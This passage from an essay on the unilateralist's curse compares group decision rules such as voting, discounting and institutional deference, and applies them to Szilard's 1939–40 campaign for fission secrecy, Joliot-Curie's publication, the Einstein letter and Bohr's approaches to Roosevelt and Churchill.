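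Rational scientists avoid the near certainty of publishing something harmful, but they still make the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time on average. The post calls them "rather lousy". Adding more scientists hardly changes that error rate. As their number grows without limit, the chance that a bad paper is published settles at about 42 per cent, and the chance that a good one is never written rises to about 19 per cent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found a similar effect in juries that must be unanimous to convict, where the probability of convicting an innocent defendant may increase with the size of the jury.

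The fifteen would even do better to let the tallest of them decide, since he is wrong only 25 per cent of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proves that the best strategy identical agents can share without communicating is always an equilibrium. He adds that they could plausibly do better if somebody gave them different roles, as happens here when one scientist decides for the group. The discount rule beat the arbitrary decider in the earlier comparison because estimates there varied in strength, so a person with unusually strong evidence could act on it. The discount rule lacks that advantage here because each scientist has only a yes or a no, and every yes is equally strong.

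Another problem with the mixed strategy is that it gives no individual a reason to keep to 15 per cent. Armstrong proved that if one agent departs from it, for instance by writing on every favourable impression, the expected result is neither better nor worse, but the group suffers badly if everybody departs from it.

The evidence is mixed on whether real people reason this way. The post cites the jury experiments by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, in which many people did vote against their own evidence, and a 2003 study of federal auctions, in which firms' bidding was impressively rational. But *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports a voting experiment that tested whether people draw the right conclusions from the fact that their vote is decisive. Between 50 and 80 per cent did not behave optimally, depending on the feedback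 they received. Their main difficulty was learning from a hypothetical event rather than an actual one. An earlier version of the work, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), reports that people kept making the mistake even with experience and hints about being decisive.

These findings are compatible. A firm that bids for leases year after year can employ people to work out what winning implies, and it loses money if they get it wrong. Somebody deciding whether to leak a secret will probably face the choice once, alone, and has to imagine that the others have stayed silent and treat that as evidence. Most of the experimental subjects found this kind of hypothetical reasoning difficult. So it is not much comfort that rational agents would largely escape the curse. Nor is it an argument against a rule, since rational agents would gain from a vote too.

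### Secrets and head counts

Deliberation ranks best in the comparison, but it is often impossible. The people who could act may not know of one another. Someone considering breaking a secrecy rule can hardly consult his colleagues, because those who disagree may report him. Sometimes discussing whether to release information would itself release it. If a few HIV researchers learn how to make the virus spread through the air, they can't ask the public whether to publish the method without revealing it.

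Consultation can also make matters worse by increasing the number of people able to act. Suppose one researcher makes a dangerous discovery whose publication would be worth −1. Acting alone, he will wrongly publish it 16 per cent of the time. If he tells four colleagues, they fail to agree, and everyone then follows his own estimate, the chance that someone publishes rises to 58 per cent. Consulting them is still likely to help if the five will probably reach agreement or accept a vote. He needs some idea of whether they will before he tells them, and perhaps he should settle with them how they will decide before he explains what the decision is about.

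Talking may help a group in ways beyond pooling information. In *Convicting the Innocent*, unanimity looks like a bad rule because jurors have reason to vote against their own evidence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to this kind of model and finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity does better than any other voting rule. So a group that talks first may be able to use unanimity safely, even though the rule looks dangerous when members decide in isolation.

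The discount rule requires no communication, but it does require an estimate of how many people could act. Someone who thinks only one other person could act will choose a threshold of 0.54. If twenty people could actually act and all make this mistake, at least one will carry out an act worth −1 about 72 per cent of the time. At the right threshold for twenty, the figure is about 4 per cent, and they would still carry out 99 per cent of acts worth +1. Overestimating the number does less harm here than underestimating it. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually apply the rule exactly. It takes more computation than humans can do in their heads, and the value of an act can rarely be stated as a single number. In practice, the rule probably amounts to demanding a much stronger case for acting than one would if nobody else could act, which is vague but better than nothing.

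### Laws that stop at the border

The institution rule has the practical advantage that people already obey many of the institutions it relies on. Its main weakness appears when an act affects several countries. If each country's scientists defer to their own law, the decision passes from individual scientists to individual governments, and the most optimistic government decides for everybody.

This problem remains even when each country has good procedures. Suppose each of the twenty countries able to cool the planet on its own lets five well-informed experts decide by majority vote. If the project is worth −1, any one country will wrongly approve it only 3 per cent of the time. But if the countries' errors are independent, at least one of the twenty will approve it 47 per cent of the time. Governments that read the same reports would do somewhat better because their errors would be correlated,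 but they might all make the same mistake.

People may also defer to somebody who is biased. A ministry that wants the programme it is supposed to assess will get the wrong answer more often than the people it overrules. The rule addresses this by telling people to defer only if universal deference would lift the curse. But each person then has to judge whether the institution is good enough, and the person most eager to act will tend to have the lowest opinion of it.

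### Who gets a vote

The vote and imagined-vote rules count the judgements of those able to act. This electorate is usually easy to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it is the right one, and they leave the question open.

One objection to a majority vote among those able to act is moral. Suppose two of the three people who can act are in favour, but almost all of the millions whom the act would affect are against it. It seems odd to let the two prevail because they won a vote of three. Such a vote could also block an act that many others favour. Many members of the public might have voted to leak the Pentagon Papers, even though the officials able to leak them presumably would not have.

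There is also a statistical reason to include people who cannot act, since they may lack the means because they thought the act was a bad idea. If twenty laboratories consider a technique whose true value is −1, about three of them will wrongly think it good. If only those three build the equipment and only they vote, the technique wins by three votes to none. The vote cannot correct their error because the laboratories that judged the technique correctly dropped out before it took place.

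According to Condorcet's theorem, enlarging an electorate makes it more likely to decide correctly only if its members are right more than half the time on average. If they are right slightly less than half the time, a large enough electorate will nearly always be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest including everyone who is competent to judge the act, or everyone it affects. If the disagreement is about what the act would do, the competent are the people to ask. If it is about which outcomes are worth having, competence matters much less, and the affected people have a stronger claim to a vote.

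Outsiders often lack the secret information they would need to vote sensibly. For an imagined vote, the working paper proposes that the HIV researchers suppose outsiders already know the method, and then ask whether most of them would want it released in the actual world, where hardly anybody knows it. This avoids disclosing the method, but the researchers must predict people's opinions in a situation that has never existed, and someone who already wants to publish will be tempted to imagine a sympathetic public.

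Making a group better at restraining its members can also be bad for everyone else. The working paper gives the example of mafia bosses in a cartel that any one of them could wreck by pulling out. If the bosses think they are serving the common good, they might follow the principle of conformity and hold the cartel together, when everyone else would prefer them to follow their own judgement and break up the cartel. The same could happen in a government department or a company whose members sincerely believe that what is good for it is good for the world.

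### The fifth country

Every rule so far binds only those who choose to follow it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries, each able to start a geoengineering project. Four agree to hold a vote and accept the result. The fifth also wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome.

If all five countries kept to the result of the vote, a project worth −1 would go ahead 3 per cent of the time. If one country voted but then followed its own estimate regardless, the figure would be 17 per cent, slightly worse than if a single country decided for everybody. The group would still be much safer than if all five followed their own estimates.

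It may be unfair to count the fifth country's vote. The other four are giving up some of their freedom to decide, and the fifth would influence them without giving up any of its own. Excluding it might also encourage countries to commit themselves. But its estimate is as informative as any other country's, and excluding its vote discards that information. It may be better to let the fifth country give evidence but not vote.

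If one of the five countries refuses to adopt a rule of restraint, that gives the other four no reason to abandon it. If they know that the fifth country acts whenever it thinks a project is good, and it hasn't acted, they can infer that its estimate was unfavourable. They should then be less inclined to go ahead than before. But their own restraint can't stop the fifth country from acting when its estimate is favourable and wrong. For that they need some means of enforcement.

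### When existing institutions already do the job

Societies have often dealt with the unilateralist's curse without knowing about it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, asks how often people need to apply the argument. He finds it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. He expects governments to handle the matter as they handle international pollution agreements, through long and tedious negotiations in which they share information and compare their estimates of the benefits. Institutions built to solve coordination problems would then solve this one as a side effect.

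In Armstrong's more everyday example, a researcher screening molecules by computer finds one that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. Many competitors are running similar searches, so the curse seems to apply. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because the long drug development process includes many stages designed to find such dangers. Markets work in a similar way. Most new businesses are probably bad ideas, and a founder who is more optimistic than everyone else should take that as a warning. Society still benefits from founders who ignore the warning, since a few of them turn out to be right.

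The malaria example is convincing because the researcher cannot bring about the harm alone. Others have to approve the drug before any patient takes it, so the first premise of the model fails. The geoengineering example is weaker. A country that ignores a pollution treaty usually adds only its own share to the total, and the agreement can survive a few such countries, but a single country with a sulfate programme could change the temperature for everybody. Negotiators would therefore have to win over or restrain every capable government, and Armstrong's confidence that they would do so rests mainly on how similar cases have gone in the past.

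He names three areas in which people should not rely on institutions to catch their mistakes. One is tail risks, which are small chances of extremely bad outcomes. Such disasters are so rare that societies forget them and prepare badly. When critics challenged experiments that could make flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general appeals to the value of knowledge. Those methods had developed for ordinary research, and nobody had reason to think they would work for a possible pandemic. Data on rare disasters are also scarce, so people fall back on models that give very different answers, and the curse gets worse as the estimates spread further apart.

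Extra care is also needed where regulation is weak. Governments in the 1920s could not control pollution effectively, so they could not prevent the disaster that followed the invention of leaded petrol. Its designer should have been much more careful than one who could expect a competent regulator to check his work. Armstrong thinks the same applies today wherever a regulator is corrupt, badly run or under the influence of the industry it oversees.

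The last is new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance and rarely regulate well when they do. The danger depends on whether anyone can fix a mistake afterwards. A small company can release a flawed product and let regulators deal with it later, but a very large one can reach so many people at once that a harmful but popular product becomes politically difficult to withdraw. A very large company should therefore not rely on its own first impression. In 2016, Armstrong gave future artificial intelligence, not the systems of the time, as an example of all three at once. Uranium research in early 1939 would also have been an example of all three.

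## Szilard and secrecy that any one physicist could break

Szilard was asking physicists to keep the chain reaction secret before anyone knew what could cause one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a scheme that Szilard put to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935. Nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only with each other. Szilard had also patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. His colleagues were unenthusiastic, since they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he was after money.

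They were right about the physics at the time. *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) records the historian's view that the patent presupposed a nuclear process nobody had found, and that no experiment supported Szilard's guesses about it. The discovery of fission later supplied the process, and by then Szilard had already been worrying about it for five years.

### Whom he asked

Szilard began with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. By Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration*, the physicist Isidor Rabi passed on the request for secrecy and reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it."

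The other obvious person was Joliot-Curie, who then signed himself Joliot. Szilard later remembered writing to him that nothing should be published if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. His letter of 2 February 1939, which survives in their correspondence, is much more tentative. Szilard wrote that physicists in America were discussing whether to hold results back but had reached no conclusion, and that he would cable if they did.

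No cable came for eight weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Paris. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot-Curie and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. On 18 March *Nature* printed their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard had not yet asked them to withhold such results, so they had not ignored a request from him.

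The campaign began in earnest that same week. German troops had just marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the Columbia physicists, like the French, had detected neutrons from fission. Nobody had yet published the number released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Szilard, Teller and two other émigrés, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf, proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

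| Who was asked | Response |
|---|---|
| Fermi and his colleagues at Columbia | Delayed two papers, Fermi against his own judgement |
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain | Supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate |
| Niels Bohr, then visiting the United States | Doubted that it would work but agreed, and drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen |
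| Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington | Promised to withhold future papers |
| Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois | Promised secrecy |
| Joliot-Curie's team in Paris | Refused |

Four émigrés with no official standing had won over nearly everyone they needed in less than three weeks.

### Why Paris published

Weisskopf's telegram went to Halban, a close friend, on 31 March. The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported on Roberts's work in February. They had misunderstood that work, which had found only a few neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back to explain this and said that Roberts's group had now promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie answered that he had studied the question and thought they should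 publish. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which appeared on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility.

Joliot-Curie explained himself in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he supported an agreement in principle, but that it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question to be effective. Others were already working on it, and newspapers were explaining where all the energy might lead. He said these were his only reasons.

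His colleagues later remembered other reasons. According to Weart, Joliot-Curie believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists. The team also feared that rivals would get the credit, and with it the money for the industrial nuclear power they hoped to develop. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

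Joliot-Curie was right that secrecy would work only if every laboratory stayed silent. If each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of staying silent, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent for two laboratories but only 35 per cent for ten. But he was wrong about how many laboratories there were. Weart finds that Columbia was the only other place then doing a similar experiment, so a pact between two groups would probably have kept the number out of print for a while.

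This mistake pushed him toward publishing, although the argument about the curse implies that someone who thinks many others could act should demand a stronger case before acting himself. A scientist who thinks many others could publish also expects one of them to do so soon, in which case his own silence would lose him the credit and protect nobody. This reasoning is sound if the others really are about to publish. It is also self-fulfilling, because each laboratory that reasons this way publishes, as the others expected.

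Joliot-Curie thought that an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. This was not an unusually optimistic view, and Szilard was the outlier. Fermi and Bohr thought much the same as Joliot-Curie, and they were right about the only kind of bomb anyone then had in mind, which used tons of natural uranium. But unlike the French, Fermi and Bohr went along with the others despite their doubts.

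The April paper quickly prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to act. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and started experiments on uranium. Weart's judgement that Szilard's effort "had failed disastrously" may be too strong, because the paper alarmed Britain as well as Germany, and British work later did a great deal to get the American bomb built. Badash (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, calls it common knowledge at the time that an enormously destructive bomb had come closer. French silence would have hidden one measurement, which a good laboratory could have made itself.

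### A majority of two to one

If Szilard remembered correctly, Fermi had accepted the delay because he was outvoted. Around 19 March, he met Szilard and Teller in Washington to discuss the two papers that Columbia had just sent to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Teller wanted to hold them back. Fermi did not, but after a long discussion he followed the vote rule, saying that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would abide by the wish of the majority.

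The delay is well documented. Szilard's correspondence with Tate and Mitchell, the editor and the publications manager of the *Physical Review*, includes a card of 28 March moving his paper from the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue. Weisskopf told Halban and Blackett by telegram that the authors had agreed to wait. But none of these messages mentions a vote, and Szilard is the only source for Fermi's promise. His account is believable, partly because he had no obvious reason to invent a story that reflects well on Fermi.

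However, the two papers had five authors, and three of them were not at the meeting. Teller was there but had written neither paper. Rabi later told Szilard that no one else in the Columbia group wanted to withhold publication. If Rabi was right, the proposal that passed by two votes to one in Washington would have lost heavily in a vote of the whole Columbia group.

The vote didn't settle things for long. Before leaving Washington, the three men heard about the first French paper, and Fermi decided there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard thought Columbia should stay silent regardless. He reasoned that the Americans would then know the French results while the French did not know theirs, so Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy. Fermi was not convinced, but he agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

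Pegram eventually decided to publish. Szilard blamed a mistake by Rabi, who had discovered that Goldhaber, in Illinois, already knew the results. Rabi concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. Weart's simpler explanation is that Pegram thought secrecy was hopeless once the French had published and refused to join. Szilard's own cable to Paris fits this explanation better, since he told Joliot-Curie that the decision to publish had come after Joliot-Curie's reply.

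### What stayed out of print in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. When Szilard raised the matter with the US government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had started with his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a uranium and graphite reactor would probably work. He had already asked the journal not to print a shorter version without his permission. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis.

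The more important secret was Fermi and Anderson's measurement of how readily graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs neutrons. A reactor of this kind needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and they found that graphite absorbed very few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind since the previous spring, asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did. Within about a year, Szilard and Fermi had each accepted a decision of Pegram's that he himself thought was wrong.

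At the end of May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper about getting energy from uranium-238, the common form of the metal. Turner had worked out that neutrons would turn it into a new element, now called plutonium, which should itself undergo fission. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy, and Turner asked the journal to wait. The implication was partly true. A few days earlier, Szilard had told Tate that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, had asked him to delay his two manuscripts.

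One paper was published despite the secrecy, a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley that appeared in the *Physical Review* on 15 June. They had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, but had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a more reliable system. He chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates Breit's first proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Within a few weeks of his letters, the physicists were censoring all American research on fission without government help.

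Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, so they would keep the credit. Szilard had offered something similar in 1939. The main difference was that Breit didn't need every physicist to agree. Most important American papers passed through Tate's office, and once he and a few other editors had joined, a physicist who disagreed would have had trouble publishing. It also helped that France was collapsing as the letters went out. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

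Editors might also have saved the 1939 scheme. *Nature*, which Blackett had expected to cooperate, printed the French estimate. If its editors had firmly committed to the scheme, Joliot-Curie's refusal might not have been enough to break it, although he could have looked for another journal.

Wellerstein considers the censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution. It grew step by step into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the people who built it expected to be temporary. The withheld papers could be published later, but the system of secrecy proved much harder to undo. In April 1946, when Szilard finally wanted to publish his reactor paper, he told Tate that an author should not have to decide whether national defence allowed it, and suggested asking the physicist Richard Tolman. Tate replied that Tolman didn't want the responsibility either and sent such papers to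 a lieutenant colonel in Tennessee. Szilard then consulted the secret official guide to what could be published.

### Did the silence slow anybody down?

The best evidence that secrecy hurt Germany concerns graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg reported that graphite absorbed more than twice as many neutrons as Fermi had found, probably because his sample was impure. The Germans gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which was rare and came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks that withholding Fermi's figure "probably forced" the Germans to depend on heavy water, and Weart thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

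Ord also gives a good reason for doubt. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published their figures in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. The Soviets gained little from the result, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite, which cannot work without enriched uranium. A paper by Fermi, a Nobel laureate, would have been harder to overlook and might have prompted somebody to repeat Bothe's measurement. So the silence probably removed one good chance for the Germans to catch their mistake, but nobody can say whether they would have taken it. The silence also left the British with the same mistake until the Americans corrected them.

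The case that withholding Turner's letter mattered is weaker than it looks. Weart suggests that the letter could have given the Germans an essential clue, but by Ord's chronology they came up with the idea of a plutonium bomb independently in July 1940, within about two months of Turner's writing to Szilard, so publication could have saved them only weeks. The Soviets learned of plutonium only in 1943, from spies. They might have learned of it sooner from Turner's letter, but for three years they overlooked the neptunium paper in the same journal where his letter would have appeared.

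Silence can also reveal a secret. In a well-known story, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked for American papers on fission, found none, and concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. Ord's version doesn't name Flerov and says that "the Soviets" drew this conclusion in 1940 because prominent scientists had disappeared from the journals. His source is a later history by Richard Rhodes, not a Soviet document. The inference is plausible, but the date looks early, since Breit's censorship began only in the middle of that year and a gap takes time to become noticeable. If the story is true, stricter American secrecy would have made the gap more revealing.

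Nobody could have inferred anything from Rotblat's silence in 1939, because he had told no one that he was keeping anything secret. By the time he confided in colleagues that September, he had little left to reveal, so he is a weaker example of the curse than Bostrom and colleagues suggest. The French estimate had been in print since April, and Thomson had resolved that spring to warn the British government. Rotblat may have encouraged people to work on a bomb, but he cannot have revealed that a chain reaction might be possible. He also told colleagues rather than the public, which was much closer to what Szilard wanted than to what Joliot-Curie did.

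### The letter to Roosevelt and the visit from Oliphant

Szilard had to persuade the American government, since only officials could decide to pay for a bomb. He had first thought of approaching Belgium, because he and Wigner were worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein was willing to write to a Belgian minister he knew. Wigner insisted on giving the State Department a chance to object, so they planned to send it a copy of the letter and wait two weeks. Then the economist Alexander Sachs advised them to go straight to the President, to whom he later delivered their letter.

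In the spring of 1939 Fermi had already described the possibilities to a committee of the US Navy, after which one of the Navy's advisers telephoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. Einstein's letter led Roosevelt to appoint the uranium committee, which met in October. The Army's representative argued at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars, and Wigner politely asked whether the Army's budget could be cut in that case. The physicists came away with a promise of $6,000. Szilard recalled that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium.

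Ord says Szilard, along with Wigner and Teller, played the largest role in getting the US government involved. Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have come at about the same time without the letter. Sachs already knew about fission and was steering Roosevelt towards it. The Navy was also looking into it, and Wellerstein suspects that some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. By about 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were too difficult to be worth the effort.

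That same year a British committee concluded, in the report that Briggs filed away, that the United States might be able to build a bomb without great difficulty. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to America to find out why nobody had replied. He told Lawrence about the results directly, and the two pressed the case in Washington. Wellerstein, who mentions an emissary without naming him, regards this as the real turning point. It persuaded the science administrator Vannevar Bush, who took control of the research away from the old committee. Ord lists Bush among the people who had been holding the programme back until then.

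The two accounts are closer than they seem. Ord also describes the letter's result as a "quite limited political commitment", and he credits Oliphant and Lawrence with the major one. Wellerstein has the better case on the date of the bomb, because the letter created the committee whose chairman put the British report in a drawer. Wellerstein allows that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

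Briggs was acting as a spoiler, whether he meant to or not, because his failure to pass on the report was enough to hold everybody up. Oliphant solved the problem by going round him. He left the decision about whether to build a bomb to others and only had to make sure they had read the report. Szilard said after the war that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant.

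### The threat to publish

In early 1940, the committee was doing nothing, and Szilard looked for a way to make it act. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* gives the popular version, in which he threatened to publish his reactor paper unless the government paid for research. This would have been a striking reversal, because he had spent a year begging others not to publish.

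Szilard recalled telling Einstein that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action. On 7 March Einstein wrote to Sachs that the papers would appear "unless they are held up", and Sachs forwarded this to Roosevelt.

But Szilard had already put the short version on hold. On 6 February he had asked Tate not to print it until he sent a telegram releasing it, and on 14 February Mitchell confirmed that her office would hold it until the telegram came. Szilard posted the long version that same day and warned Tate only that officials might ask for a delay, which he thought unlikely. That spring, though, he told Tate he was anxious that the long version not be printed until he had definitely heard that the administration had no objection. By then he was clearly not prepared to publish without permission. He did want to put pressure on the government,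 but he seems to have been bluffing, and he wanted action in general more than a particular sum. The committee had promised the $6,000 months earlier.

It is hard to tell whether the bluff worked. The committee met on 27 April, but Briggs had already been about to call a meeting at an admiral's request. Pegram had gone to see the admiral because Szilard's paper had put him in an awkward position, so the paper may have had more effect through Pegram than through the President. It would also have been unwise for Szilard to carry out his threat, because publishing the paper to punish American inaction would have given the Germans a reactor design.

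### The petition of July 1945

Szilard was chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory from 1942 to 1946, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). By the summer of 1945 Germany had surrendered, and his original reason for wanting a bomb was gone. In July he organised a petition, which Teller declined to back. It asked the government to give Japan an informed opportunity to surrender, and to consider fully the danger of starting an arms race before deciding to use the weapon.

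Wellerstein confirms that Szilard feared an arms race during the war, not just in hindsight. Bohr and Bush had the same worry at the time.

A petition was much easier to organise than the silence of 1939 because it did not need everyone. Szilard lost only one signature when Teller refused, whereas Joliot-Curie's refusal had ended the whole scheme. But neither the petition nor a poll that month of the Chicago scientists' opinions on using the bomb was binding. A signatory acting alone could only have told the public, which would have meant breaking the secrecy that Szilard had campaigned for since before the war. The decision belonged to Truman, who used the bomb on Japan without any real warning.

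## Bohr and Teller, who needed someone else's decision

Bohr wanted the Soviet Union to hear about the atomic bomb before anyone used it, and Teller wanted the United States to build a much bigger one. Neither man could do this alone, so each had to find and persuade people who had the authority.

A person acts alone when his action takes effect whether or not anyone else agrees to it. He persuades when someone else still has to act and is free to refuse, and he accepts a refusal. If a player asks the captain for permission to tell the coach about the party, hears no and tells the coach anyway, he has acted alone, even though he asked first.

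The unilateralist's curse is much weaker for people who need someone else's approval, but only if that person can check what they tell him. Among twenty scientists with independent errors, at least one will wrongly favour a project worth −1 about 97 per cent of the time. If that scientist can act alone, the project goes ahead. If he needs the approval of a president who judges as well as he does and makes up his own mind, the chance that it goes ahead falls to 15 per cent, about the same as if the president had thought of the project himself. If the president instead believes whichever scientist comes to see him, the chance returns to 97 per cent.

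### What Bohr wanted to tell Stalin

After spending the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos, Bohr set out his plan in a letter to Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British side of the project. As Aaserud summarises it, Bohr thought that the bomb would make a new approach to international relations necessary, and that the urgent need for trust should also make one easier to achieve. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, a later open letter giving his own account, Bohr (1950) quotes his memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945, which explain the argument more fully.

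Bohr expected the Western monopoly on the bomb to be short, because simpler production methods would soon give any country with large industrial resources enormous destructive power. He thought that without an agreement on control, a permanent danger to everyone might outweigh any temporary advantage. An agreement would be worthless unless each country could see what the others were doing. This required free access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major plant, industrial or military, with a standing committee of experts to recommend changes as the technology developed. Bohr thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to trust allies who had hidden the bomb from it until they used it, so the governments had to start talking before the bomb was used.

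Aaserud writes that Bohr wanted to begin by telling the Soviets only that the bomb existed. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes a broader plan to share the technology openly with all nations. Bohr's memoranda fit Aaserud's version better, since they made technical openness part of an agreement that would also open Soviet plants to inspection.

The weakest step in Bohr's argument is his prediction of the Soviet response. He told Roosevelt there were many reasons to think that other countries would welcome such an approach and cooperate loyally in enforcing controls. But Stalin ran a closed state, and inspection would have required him to give up far more than his allies. Bohr had visited the Soviet Union in 1934 and had friends among its physicists, but this gave him little basis for predicting what its rulers would do. Because his estimate was so hopeful,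 he had good reason to seek someone else's judgement before acting on it, and he did so.

Bohr had long preferred private appeals. When the Soviet authorities stopped the physicist Peter Kapitza from returning to Cambridge in the mid-1930s, Ernest Rutherford asked Bohr to sign a joint protest by prominent European scientists. Bohr thought this might cause offence and recommended a personal appeal instead. When another Soviet physicist, Lev Landau, disappeared a few years later, Bohr wrote personally to Stalin.

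### Churchill, Roosevelt and the Hyde Park memorandum

Bohr needed both Roosevelt and Churchill to agree because they had promised in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 that neither government would give a third party information about the bomb without the other's consent. If two leaders judge independently, they will both approve a proposal worth +1 only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for one leader alone, but they will both approve a proposal worth −1 less than 3 per cent of the time.

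Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had put the plan to Roosevelt, said that the President was impressed and urged Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the postwar situation on this basis. Anderson and the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, arranged for Bohr to travel to England. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, worried that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would prevent a desperately busy prime minister from understanding him.

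Dale was right. Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. He seems not to have let Bohr explain himself fully, and talked about other matters with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr tried again six days later. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he described the progress of the American project and warned of how it could change relations between countries.

Roosevelt was much friendlier. He read an eight-page memorandum from Bohr and met him on 26 August. According to Langosco's (2022) summary, in *Linkpost*, of a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed the Soviets should be approached and expected Churchill to come round.

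Just over three weeks later, Churchill visited Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York, and they initialled a short memorandum on "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) gives its three points. First, the leaders rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" with a view to international control, and said they might use the bomb against Japan after mature consideration. Second, they agreed that their countries would keep collaborating after the war. Third, they called for inquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill went further in a letter to Cherwell, writing that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

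Roosevelt may have changed his mind, or he may only have been polite to Bohr in August. Nobody can tell from the official record, because he kept no minutes of his informal talks with Churchill, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the visit explains. After Roosevelt's death in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the memorandum, so the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs. The official American edition of Churchill's covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, leaves out the point about Bohr.

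The two leaders also seem to have rejected an announcement to the world, when Bohr had proposed a confidential approach to one ally. That week, on 22 September, Cherwell described Bohr's ideas at a White House meeting. Bush wrote down his understanding that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and control of the bomb after the war by Britain and America, which would jointly keep the peace. The last part is close to the opposite of Bohr's plan. Either Cherwell had misunderstood Bohr or Bush had misunderstood Cherwell. Unlike a person who acts alone and carries out his own idea, one who works through intermediaries may have his idea refused in a form he wouldn't recognise.

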